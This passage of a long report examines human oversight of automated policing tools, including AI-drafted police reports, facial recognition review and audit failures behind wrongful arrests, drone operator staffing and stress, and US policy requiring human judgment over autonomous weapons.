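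Researchers have had little chance to study how officers edit machine-drafted reports. EFF found that Draft One was designed not to keep its drafts. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and no record showed which words in the report came from the software. If an officer later gave evidence in court that contradicted the report, a defence lawyer could not tell whether the officer or the software had introduced the error.

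### Disclosure and draft-retention laws

Utah and California have both passed laws on machine-drafted police reports. Utah's took effect on 7 May 2025 (AGORA, *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*). California's governor approved a stricter law that October (GovBuddy, *Senate Bill No. 524*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table draws on summaries from the Utah Legislature and the California Senate, and on a law firm's guide, AWAttorneys' *SB 524*.

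| Requirement | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Agency policy on AI | Yes | Yes |
| Notice in the report that AI helped to write it | Yes | Yes |
| Officer's confirmation of having reviewed the report | Yes | Yes |
| First draft kept | No | As long as the final report |
| Record of who created the report and which recordings the AI used | No | Yes |

Requiring officers to confirm that they reviewed a report makes it harder for them to blame the software, but it does not make them better at finding errors. An officer who skims a draft can sign the same statement as one who replays the recording. If the report is wrong, the officer who signed it is answerable, even if the department left no time for checking because it counted on the software to save time. An officer denied that time would be in Elish's moral crumple zone.

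California's rule on drafts is more useful because it lets other people see what the officer changed. A department could use the drafts to find officers who almost never correct anything, and researchers could finally study how officers edit. An unchanged draft is still ambiguous, since the officer may have read it carefully and found no mistakes. Someone has to compare it with the recording to find out. In a criminal case, that may be a defence lawyer, months after the officer signed the report.

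According to AWAttorneys, the California law covers AI that drafts a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It might therefore not cover an officer who types notes into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a report, and the department might not know that the officer had used AI.

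## Audits, surveys and wrongful arrests: whether facial recognition matches are checked

Police policies usually treat a retrospective facial recognition match as a lead that somebody must check before an arrest, but these policies don't prove that the checks take place. In November 2026, official reviews in New York and in England and Wales found large gaps in the evidence that they do.

### The checks that policy promises

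A retrospective search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop camera. Where a force has a full set of safeguards, these steps come before any arrest:

1. An investigator submits the probe image and gives a reason for the search.
2. Software compares the image with a database and returns a candidate list.
3. A trained reviewer rejects every candidate or selects one as a possible match.
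4. A second reviewer repeats the comparison.
5. A ranking supervisor approves the match for release.
6. The investigator receives it as a lead.
7. The investigator looks for independent evidence that this person committed the crime.

New York police search arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), and their rules call for both a second reviewer and a supervisor. Police in England and Wales mostly search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The investigating officer there usually does the second review.

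The reviewers and the supervisor all judge how much two faces look alike, so they can all mistake a close lookalike for the offender. Independent evidence, such as a phone's location, a card payment or a fingerprint, can rule out an innocent person however close the resemblance.

### Missing reviews in New York

New York's police inspector general, in the city's Department of Investigation, examined police face searches after a complaint from the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* summarises the findings. The specialist Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. The Intelligence Division ran its own searches and recorded about 33% of those from 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review.

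The 26,000 analyses and the 33% come from different units and cover different periods, so they cannot be combined to conclude that more than 8,000 searches went unsupervised. Without the Intelligence Division's total, nobody can turn its percentage into a number of searches.

The 33% also can't be read as the share of searches that broke the rules, because the inspector general found the written requirement for supervisory review ambiguous, and some searches may have produced no candidate for a supervisor to approve. The office recommended that supervisors consistently approve potential matches.

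The records of peer review were worse in one respect, since in some cases police units had not documented the reviews at all. In those cases, an auditor or defence lawyer cannot later tell whether a reviewer compared the faces without recording it or nobody compared them.

Supervisors did leave a record when officers wanted to search photographs held outside the department. Between October 2023 and October 2025 they approved 98 such requests, all of which went to Customs and Border Protection, a federal agency. The records contained no refusals and little explanation of the approvals, which did not follow the department's policy at the time. Supervisors may have talked officers out of weak requests before anyone logged them, but the records look much as they would if supervisors had approved every request without checking it.

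The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD POST Act Violations* (2025) describes a wrongful arrest in which a second facial recognition search overrode the first. A detective investigating public lewdness sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, which told her it had found no match. A few hours later she recorded a possible match as coming from that section, though it had come from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division. Police then arrested Trevis Williams, who was innocent.

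The first unit's answer was evidence in Williams's favour, but the later record didn't mention it. Repeated searches are risky even when officers record them properly. If the offender is in neither of two databases, and each search has a 5% chance of producing a convincing lookalike, searching both raises the chance of getting at least one to nearly 10%. The inspector general warned that the units' separate record systems could lead to duplicate searches and conflicting results. The department says it has since moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one centre and its requests into a central system.

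Reviewers also need to know whether somebody has altered the probe image. If an editor fills in a blurred jaw, a reviewer may compare the candidate with the editor's guess. The department's software included a paintbrush tool and let users export photographs to edit elsewhere, which went beyond what department policy allowed. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively but said that current staff do not. A city law passed in 2025 requires the police to keep both the original and the altered photograph, record the changes and audit facial recognition every year. The police had rejected similar recommendations in 2022.

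Continued outside checks depend partly on staffing. The inspector general's office had ten employees in May 2026, down from 37 in 2017, according to Streetsblog's *Mayor Mamdani Has Not Staffed Up NYPD Oversight Office* (2026). The office had five open investigations in April, compared with about two dozen in earlier years.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

UK ministers have relied heavily on human checks of facial recognition matches. In Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary questions, the government answers concerns about a biased algorithm by saying that a match is only ever one piece of intelligence in a wider investigation. The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

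Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that experienced investigators generally understood the need to corroborate a match, but some less experienced ones did not know a match was intelligence, not evidence. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on the software and taken inappropriate action. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to ask for searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

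HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* describes facial recognition as potentially valuable and proportionate, because it can quickly identify suspects and missing or dead people without a public appeal that spreads their pictures. But forces generally could not show that it had improved their performance. Their use of it also varied, with two forces each making over 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026 and several making fewer than 1,000.

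Each force is supposed to audit 1% of its search records. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy among forces, collected the results for England and Wales:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

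Two forces complied, and ten did more than they had to. The other 31, nearly three-quarters of the total, either did not do the audit or could not show that they had.

An audit that finds no problems would give limited reassurance in a small force. Suppose investigators act without corroboration after one search in every 100, and each force audits 1% of its searches. A force with 1,000 searches a year would audit ten and have about a 90% chance of finding no such case. A force with 25,000 would audit 250 and miss the problem only about 8% of the time. Small forces should probably audit a fixed minimum number of searches, and the auditor should follow each match into the investigation, because the search record alone may not show what the detective did next.

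The inspectors also found custody photographs that police should have deleted but had left available to face searches. Comparing the faces more carefully would not correct this, because a reviewer cannot tell from a face that the photograph should no longer be in the database.

### What database users said they knew

Alongside the inspection, the Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users. Nearly two-thirds of the 779 respondents could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, Biometric Update reports. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this.

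The two-thirds who recalled no recent training may include some who were trained earlier. The mistake about evidence is more worrying because most existing guidance and training is for database operators, and investigators who only receive the results might well do worse.

Only 13% of eligible users responded, which implies that there are about 6,000 eligible users. About 260 respondents gave the wrong answer or were unsure. The share of all users who did not know the right answer could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if everyone who ignored the survey knew it, to about 91%, if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely, and users interested in the subject were perhaps more likely to respond, which would make the results too optimistic. The survey is good evidence that hundreds of people with access to the database misunderstand a basic rule, but poor evidence of how common the misunderstanding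 is.

### A biased algorithm puts more weight on the reviewer

The National Physical Laboratory tested the German firm Cognitec's algorithm, which the national database uses, by searching for people who were not in the database, so each search should ideally have returned nobody. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a lower threshold, 0.04% of searches for white people returned a false match, compared with 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black women was 9.9%.

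If police ran 10,000 such searches for each group, reviewers would see false candidates in about four searches for white people and 550 for Black people. If they approved a wrong face in a fifth of these searches, close to the worst average in the 2026 experiment with volunteers, they would pass on about one false lead about a white person and 110 about Black people. Reviewers in this example are equally careful with both groups, but they make more errors in searches for Black people because the software returns far more false candidates.

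Police chiefs tried a stricter threshold, which reduced both false matches and correct ones. They announced the change to forces in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month after officers complained about the effect on their work. The extra leads may have been worth keeping, since some of them presumably solved crimes. But the decision relied on reviewers and investigators to catch the extra false matches, when nobody had good records of how well they did so.

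The inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of harm to individuals, but attributed this more to luck than to design. The government has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, a French company, and says that independent tests found no significant bias. It plans to make the algorithm available to police in 2027. The change should make reviewers' work somewhat easier, but it will not ensure that investigators look for independent evidence.

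### The Information Commissioner's audits and the planned law

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited several police forces' use of facial recognition between 2025 and 2026. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* describes "a mixed picture" in which forces generally had a documented legal basis for using the technology but still needed to make significant improvements. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the first five audits produced 107 recommendations, of which forces fully accepted 93 and partly accepted the rest.

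Greater Manchester Police did worst on retrospective searches. The ICO had only "limited" assurance that the force was complying with the law. The force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined staff roles, which makes it hard to say who should have rejected a bad match.

The ICO audited London's Metropolitan Police last. It made 11 recommendations on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective searches, and the three it marked urgent all concerned retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The force's data protection officer appeared "detached" from oversight of retrospective searches. Staff said they searched the national database only when the force's own system found no match, but the force had not documented this process well. As in New York, a second search after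 a failed first one deserves extra caution.

The ICO nevertheless rated London's use of both technologies "reasonable", the same rating it gave most other forces. The rating covers policies, records and compliance with data protection law, but not how often reviewers approve the wrong person. A force could follow data protection rules closely even if its detectives did not corroborate matches.

The Police Reform Bill may fill some of these gaps. The Home Office says the bill will create an independent body that can pause deployments, and will require evidence from independent tests that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the new regulator will also be consulted on a code of practice.

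The power to pause deployments suits live camera vans better than retrospective searches by detectives, as does the promise that police will use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. HMICFRS has recommended a statutory code specifically for retrospective searches and independent oversight of every kind of police facial recognition. It wants all forces to have a policy by mid-2027 and a national system with mandatory training by December 2027. The code would be the obvious place to specify what independent evidence an officer needs before arresting someone.

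### How an innocent person gets past the checks

American wrongful-arrest cases show more than the audits do about what happens after a match. Most of the details come from lawsuits and the ACLU, which represents some of the people arrested, so police may dispute parts of these accounts.

The case against Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, began when a woman impersonating account holders withdrew money from banks in Maryland. A bank investigator posted the suspect's picture to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports that somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name and photograph. The investigator passed the match to police in Montgomery County.

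No police reviewer had run the search or examined the rest of the candidate list. A detective compared the suspect's picture with an older photograph of Williams and offered this as confirmation. The ACLU calls such a check "worthless" because it shows only that software designed to find a similar face has found one. A careful reviewer can reject some lookalikes, so "worthless" is a little too strong, but the comparison could not add much to the search. The detective's application for charges did not disclose the search.

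In Maryland, a court official decides whether the police have enough evidence to charge someone. Police in Anne Arundel County, one of three counties that charged Williams, pointed to this independent review when asked about the case. But the official has little reason to ask how many other people look like the suspect if the police report says a detective identified her and the official does not know that the match came from software.

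Security staff at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrant during a routine identity check in 2021. Williams spent 23 days in a local jail before police flew her to Maryland, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial-recognition software sent her to jail for months*. An officer there told her, "It's very obvious it's you." Williams insisted she had never been to Maryland before her arrest, offered to take a polygraph and said relatives could give her an alibi. She spent six months in jail in total.

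*'That wasn't me'*, a Washington Post article carried by The Spokesman-Review, notes that Williams had previous convictions for writing bad cheques. These probably made the match more convincing, but they were weaker support than they seemed, because everyone in a database of arrest photographs has been arrested before. An investigator who treats the record as separate evidence may be counting part of the search result twice.

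In November 2023 a man approached a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A statewide face search system run by the Pinellas County sheriff returned a list of possible matches that included Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon alleges in a lawsuit, described in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, that the investigating officer treated his place on the list as a near-certain identification and omitted evidence in his favour from the warrant application.

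The suspect was reportedly a regular customer at the restaurant. Dillon was unlikely to be one because he lives five hours' drive away, and the officer could have asked staff about this or checked where he had been. That December, Dillon denied any involvement. Police arrested him eight months later, and he spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for bail. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames the area's wrongful arrests on police treating candidates as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate.

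Police can also treat a match as stronger evidence after another agency passes it on. According to a lawsuit summarised in Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the search that produced Angela Lipps's photograph as a lead in a series of bank thefts. The match related to a fake identity card used in the thefts, not to a confirmed picture of the thief. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then applied for a warrant, although no bank witness had identified Lipps and she allegedly did not resemble the woman on the surveillance video.

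TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. She was in jail until Christmas Eve. Her lawyer cleared her with bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. If the detective had obtained those records before asking for the warrant, she probably would not have been arrested.

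Fewer details are public about British cases. Big Brother Watch names Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours after a false match, and mentions a roofer from north-west London who ended up in court. It does not say what the reviewer or the investigating officer did in either case, so it is unclear which check failed. British policy makes the investigating officer responsible for corroboration, which suggests the failure was at that step, but a bad comparison by the reviewer could have contributed.

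A written rule does not seem to have protected Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 after a facial recognition match. He later showed that he had not been at the bank. He says in his lawsuit that the department's policy treated a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead and ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects US officials from such claims.

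The ruling gives detectives a personal reason to look for other evidence. It also puts the legal risk on the last person in the process, which will sometimes be fair. A detective who ignores an alibi deserves more of the blame than one who receives a match from another agency with the words "possible" and "lead" removed.

### When a photo line-up repeats the machine's mistake

Detectives who know they need more than a facial recognition match often show the suspect's photograph to a witness. In a typical US photo line-up, the witness sees the suspect among five "fillers", people known to be innocent who fit the same general description. If the witness picks the suspect, the police appear to have two pieces of evidence, the match and the witness's identification.

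A witness's identification of a suspect in a line-up is not independent of the software match that put the suspect there. The software has searched perhaps millions of photographs for the face most like the offender's, whereas the fillers only have to look roughly similar. An innocent person selected by the software may therefore look more like the offender than anyone else in the line-up. An honest witness with a good memory could easily pick that person, and this becomes more likely as the software gets better at finding lookalikes.

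In an invented example, a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect found by ordinary detective work 5% of the time. A pick is then 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so a detective who was 50% sure of the suspect's guilt beforehand should now be about 92% sure. If the suspect instead came from a face search, and the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, a pick is only one and a half times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and the detective should be just 60% sure. The witness could make the same choice with the same apparent confidence in both cases.

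Detroit police more than once arrested the wrong person after relying on an identification that followed a face search. When a search pointed to Robert Williams in a watch theft, they showed his photograph to a security contractor, who picked him. The contractor had not been in the shop and had only watched the video, so the identification rested on the same footage the software had used. In 2023 police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours after a robbery victim picked her from a line-up that followed another face search.

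Detroit's rules already barred officers from arresting someone on a facial recognition match alone. Officers could satisfy that rule by holding a line-up, without finding any evidence independent of the person's face.

### Detroit's settlement and the fall in searches

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement:

- police may not arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one;
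- they may not put someone in a line-up because of a face search unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime;
- officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour;
- the department must audit cases since 2017 in which it used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on line-ups is the most useful because it requires a detective to have independent evidence, for example that the person was in Detroit that day, before a witness sees the photograph. It also protects the witness, because seeing a convincing lookalike may change their memory of the offender.

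Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). All nine of the 2025 searches concerned Black men, and only one produced an investigative lead.

The settlement probably contributed to the drop, but searches were already falling, and the publicity and other lawsuits would have made detectives cautious anyway. Fewer searches should lead to fewer wrongful arrests, though they may also lead to fewer solved crimes. The counts do not show whether detectives found suspects in other ways. A member of the city's police oversight board said it was a good thing if police hardly used the technology, which makes sense if it is meant to be a last resort.

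The figures cannot show whether the remaining matches are checked better. Detroit had one known wrongful arrest from the 236 searches it made in 2021 and 2023. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would have led to about 0.16 wrongful arrests if the new rules had no effect. At its current pace, the department would need decades to show an improvement this way. The audit of old warrants could reveal much more if it records what evidence detectives had besides the match.

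### Why known wrongful arrests do not give an error rate

Police reply that these cases are few among a great many searches. Computer Weekly reports that South Wales Police responded to its ICO audit by saying its use of the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest. The statement also mentioned the absence of false alerts, so it seems to have been mainly about live cameras. In April 2026 the ACLU knew of 14 wrongful arrests across the United States, and its lawyers counted at least 15 when they filed Dillon's lawsuit. New York's Facial Identification Section alone did about 26,000 analyses in a year. Witnesses and detectives also identified the wrong people long before police used facial recognition, and face searches may have cleared some innocent suspects.

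Nobody knows how many errors go unnoticed, so the reply does not show that errors are rare, though it is a fair warning against treating the famous cases as typical. Kimberlee Williams did not learn for years that a face search had led police to her, and the ACLU says it is now too late for her to sue. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail, or whom police release after an hour, may never find out. The known cases tend to involve people who had a strong alibi and a lawyer who asked the right questions.

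Dividing wrongful arrests by the number of searches is also misleading, since most searches may lead nowhere. UK police request roughly 300,000 searches each year. If, for example, 2% of them produced a match, ten wrongful arrests would be one in 30,000 searches but one in about 600 matches. If those ten were only a tenth of the actual total, the rate would be one in 60 matches. The rate per arrest that followed a match would be higher still.

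An error rate that divided Trevis Williams's arrest by the 26,000 analyses would also be wrong, because it would attribute the error to a unit that had correctly found no match.

To estimate how often face matches lead to wrongful arrests, an auditor could take a random sample of arrests that followed a match and trace each to its outcome. If none of 300 arrests were of the wrong person, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Some cases would remain uncertain, because neither dropped charges nor a guilty plea is conclusive. A simpler measure is the share of those arrests for which the police had independent evidence before the arrest. If someone recorded the face search, an auditor can determine this from the case file without deciding who was guilty.

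## How police operators compare with military operators

Armed forces began watching people through drone cameras years before most police did, and researchers have studied military crews in more depth. Military crews and police pilots look at similar pictures on similar screens, but the military findings may not apply directly to police, because military crews are larger, work under different law and may kill the person on the screen.

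### The military drone crew

Two people operate the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone the size of a small aeroplane. The pilot flies it and fires its weapons. The sensor operator points the cameras and holds a laser on the target to guide a missile. A mission intelligence coordinator passes information between them and analysts elsewhere, who study the same video. A commander outside the crew decides whether to strike, often with advice from a military lawyer.

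A sensor operator who thinks a bundle is a rifle therefore has to say so to people who can disagree. This does not always prevent mistakes. In February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for several hours. Analysts in Florida reported seeing children, but the crew played this down, and the commander on the ground came to believe the vehicles carried only fighters. US helicopters attacked and killed as many as 23 civilians. The general who investigated criticised the crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional, and found failures at the command posts.

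The analysts had seen what mattered, but the commander heard a weaker version of their doubts. Police who add a second observer to a drone call would face the same risk if that observer could speak to officers only through the pilot.

### The people behind a one-person swarm

One user gave orders to 174 vehicles in the OFFSET exercise that Taranta and colleagues describe, but that user was part of a team. Over several years of field experiments, the team divided its work into five roles, each about as much as one person could handle without becoming overloaded:

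- The swarm commander set objectives, planned the mission and changed the plan as events unfolded, but did not give orders to the robots.
- The swarm operator turned the plan into orders for the robots and reported what they found.
- The swarm health engineer monitored the network and the robots, and fixed faults remotely.
- The field operations officer managed deployment, recovery, repairs and safety.
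- Field support staff did the physical work of moving and maintaining the robots.

In the final exercise, four people each filled one of the first four roles, with eight or nine support staff and a network engineer from an equipment supplier. Dividing the 174 vehicles by the whole team gives about 13 vehicles per person. The four core members were experts in the system, so a newly trained team might need more people.

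Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the hardware improves. A trailer at the exercise already stored, charged and launched some of the drones automatically, much as a police dock does. The health engineer may be harder to replace, because hardware faults and gaps in the automation caused most of the operator's difficulties and left robots idle. Such faults could be more dangerous in police work than at a training range, since a police drone may be above a busy road when one occurs.

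### What one police pilot does alone

| Function | Military drone crew | OFFSET swarm team | Police drone unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the task | Commander | Swarm commander | Often the pilot |
| Direct the machine | Pilot | Swarm operator | Pilot, with software |
| Interpret what it sees | Sensor operator and analysts | Mostly software, which read printed tags | Pilot |
| Pass on information | Crew and intelligence coordinator | Swarm operator | Pilot, sometimes with an officer on the radio |
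| Deal with faults | Crew and technicians | Swarm health engineer | Pilot first, then a technician or the vendor |
| Launch and recover | Separate ground crew | Field operations officer and support staff | Dock or rooftop staff |
| Give legal advice during the task | Military lawyer | Nobody | Usually nobody |

Dallas's drone pilots choose most of the calls they respond to, direct the drone, interpret the video and describe it over the radio. A small unarmed drone at a car crash does not need the staff of a Reaper, and police would gain little from having a lawyer watch every flight. A department can settle many legal questions beforehand, such as when a pilot may zoom in on a window.

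The lack of a second observer is the more serious gap. On calls about weapons, an analyst in the real-time crime centre could watch the same video and describe it to officers before hearing the pilot's description. In the face-matching experiments, people gave better answers when they did not know someone else's. The extra check would take an analyst away from other work for a few minutes, but only on calls where a wrong description could get someone shot.

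Armed forces are turning this work into specialised careers. In October 2026 the acting head of the US Army ordered it to expand its career fields for unmanned systems and robotics, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Most US local police departments have fewer than ten officers, so they cannot have a separate pilot, analyst and technician on every shift. Neighbouring departments could share a unit that has all three on each shift.

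### Stress and exhaustion in Air Force crews

The US Air Force reported in 2011 that 46% of the Predator and Reaper pilots it surveyed had high operational stress, as did 48% of the sensor operators on the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that carries no weapons. The similar rates suggest that killing was not the main cause of the stress. Crews complained of long hours and frequent shift changes.

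Wayne Chappelle and colleagues at the Air Force's school of aerospace medicine later repeated the survey with Predator and Reaper crews. About half of those invited (1,094 people) took part. Of these, 10.7% reported high distress and 1.6% reported high levels of post-traumatic stress symptoms. Crews were most troubled by low staffing, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours.

In another paper, Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% of 1,084 drone operators had symptoms that met the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Studies of troops returning from deployment had found rates of 10% to 18%. However, the Air Force's medical records showed a rate below 1% among drone operators. Crews may have been hiding symptoms from their doctors, perhaps because a diagnosis can stop someone from flying.

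In a 2013 study, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found no significant difference in mental health problems after adjusting for age, deployments and other factors. This is some evidence against the idea that remote warfare is unusually harmful to pilots, but the records probably understate the problems of both groups.

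The main causes of stress in these surveys could easily occur in police drone units. A unit that runs around the clock with too few pilots would have rotating shifts and long hours, whether or not its pilots saw anything disturbing. Police pilots also watch shootings, crashes and suicide attempts. For them, as for control-room analysts, emergency call-takers may be a closer comparison than military crews who fire missiles.

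Other strains are specific to killing. Military crews may watch a man with his family for days, kill him and then keep watching to count the dead. Most police flights last minutes, and the drone is unarmed. But a police pilot who reports a gun may later learn that officers shot a man holding a phone. That pilot could feel responsible for a death much as a military crew might, and may also know the officers and the neighbourhood.

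Police departments could give their pilots the same questionnaires, but should pool the results, because if 4% of pilots had serious symptoms, a unit of 20 would have about a 44% chance of finding no cases. The answers should also be anonymous, since police pilots might fear losing their jobs as much as military pilots do.

### Boredom between calls

Joh describes ordinary patrol as long stretches of boredom broken by brief moments of potential danger. Supervising automated drones can follow the same pattern. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, and her colleagues ran a simulation in which volunteers supervised several unmanned vehicles for four hours while software did most of the planning. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

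On average, the volunteers were distracted for almost half of the session. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session. That person checked the system at regular intervals and gave it just enough attention. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

Checking at intervals works when a task can wait for the next check. It would work for a drone flying to a call, but poorly for one hovering over a fight, where a weapon may be visible for only a few seconds. Idle time also varies greatly between departments. Dallas launched a drone about every 22 minutes during operating hours, while Montgomery County's drones answered fewer than five calls a day in 2024.

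A supervisor could try to keep pilots in a quiet unit alert by giving them work they can drop immediately, such as reviewing recordings of earlier flights, or by rotating them with analysts. Telling them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long. Pilots already sort incoming calls, which probably helps to keep them alert.

### What the Pentagon means by human judgment

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop because it engages only targets that a person has selected. Some autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, who can monitor and halt an attack. Others can select and engage targets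 without further human action once someone activates them, and the directive does not prohibit any of these types.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term that can vary with the weapon, the setting and the function within a weapon. Judgment does not require manual control, so a commander who decides where, when and why to use an autonomous weapon may satisfy the directive even if nobody approves each target.

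The other requirements are more concrete. The military must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who try to defeat them. A weapon that cannot complete an attack as its commander intended must stop or prompt the operator for input. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the military must retest a system if machine learning changes how it operates. Covered weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

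Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the updated directive for repeating the phrase about appropriate judgment without clarifying it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could act without an operator, and that the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of its policy. A policy change could remove the human approval without any change to the weapon, much as a software setting can turn a police drone's "approve" button into a "cancel" button.

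The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers both lethal and non-lethal force but excludes unarmed platforms. A similar rule for police would cover a drone with a stun weapon but not one that only films. Yet a pilot's mistaken description can also lead to a shooting, so police need rules about the information operators pass on as well as about weapons.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the military directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The new version did not seem to have been published by early December. A draft defence bill from a Senate committee would put the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

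In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the guidance describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

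A written policy may also have little effect on the people who build the systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten officials are too few to represent 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But there is a similar problem in England and Wales, where most police forces could not show that they had done the required audits of face searches.

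### What war allows and policing does not

In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack members of the enemy's armed forces because of the side they are on, even if they are asleep or retreating. They may not attack people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and they may not target civilians unless those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. The law allows an attack that will probably kill some civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

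Police do not have an enemy in the military sense, and no rule lets them accept bystanders' deaths to gain an advantage. An officer needs grounds that concern a particular person, such as reasonable suspicion for a stop. Under the United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of force, officers should try other means before using force where possible, and may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

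US constitutional law is less strict. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable officer on the scene could have used the same force, and did not require officers to exhaust every alternative. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) bars police from shooting a fleeing suspect who poses no serious threat. Many departments set stricter rules.

Suppose a drone camera shows a man on a roof with a rifle. A military crew mainly needs to know whether he belongs to the enemy's forces or is taking part in the fighting. A police pilot needs to know what the man is doing with the rifle and whom he might hurt, since in much of the United States he may be allowed to own and carry it. Software that reliably recognises rifles would therefore help the police pilot less than the military crew.

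### Police robots that use force

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded nine other people. A little over two hours after the gun battle began, police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it by remote control to where he had barricaded himself, and detonated it, killing him. In *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, Sinclair (2018) calls this the start of a new age in American police use of lethal force.

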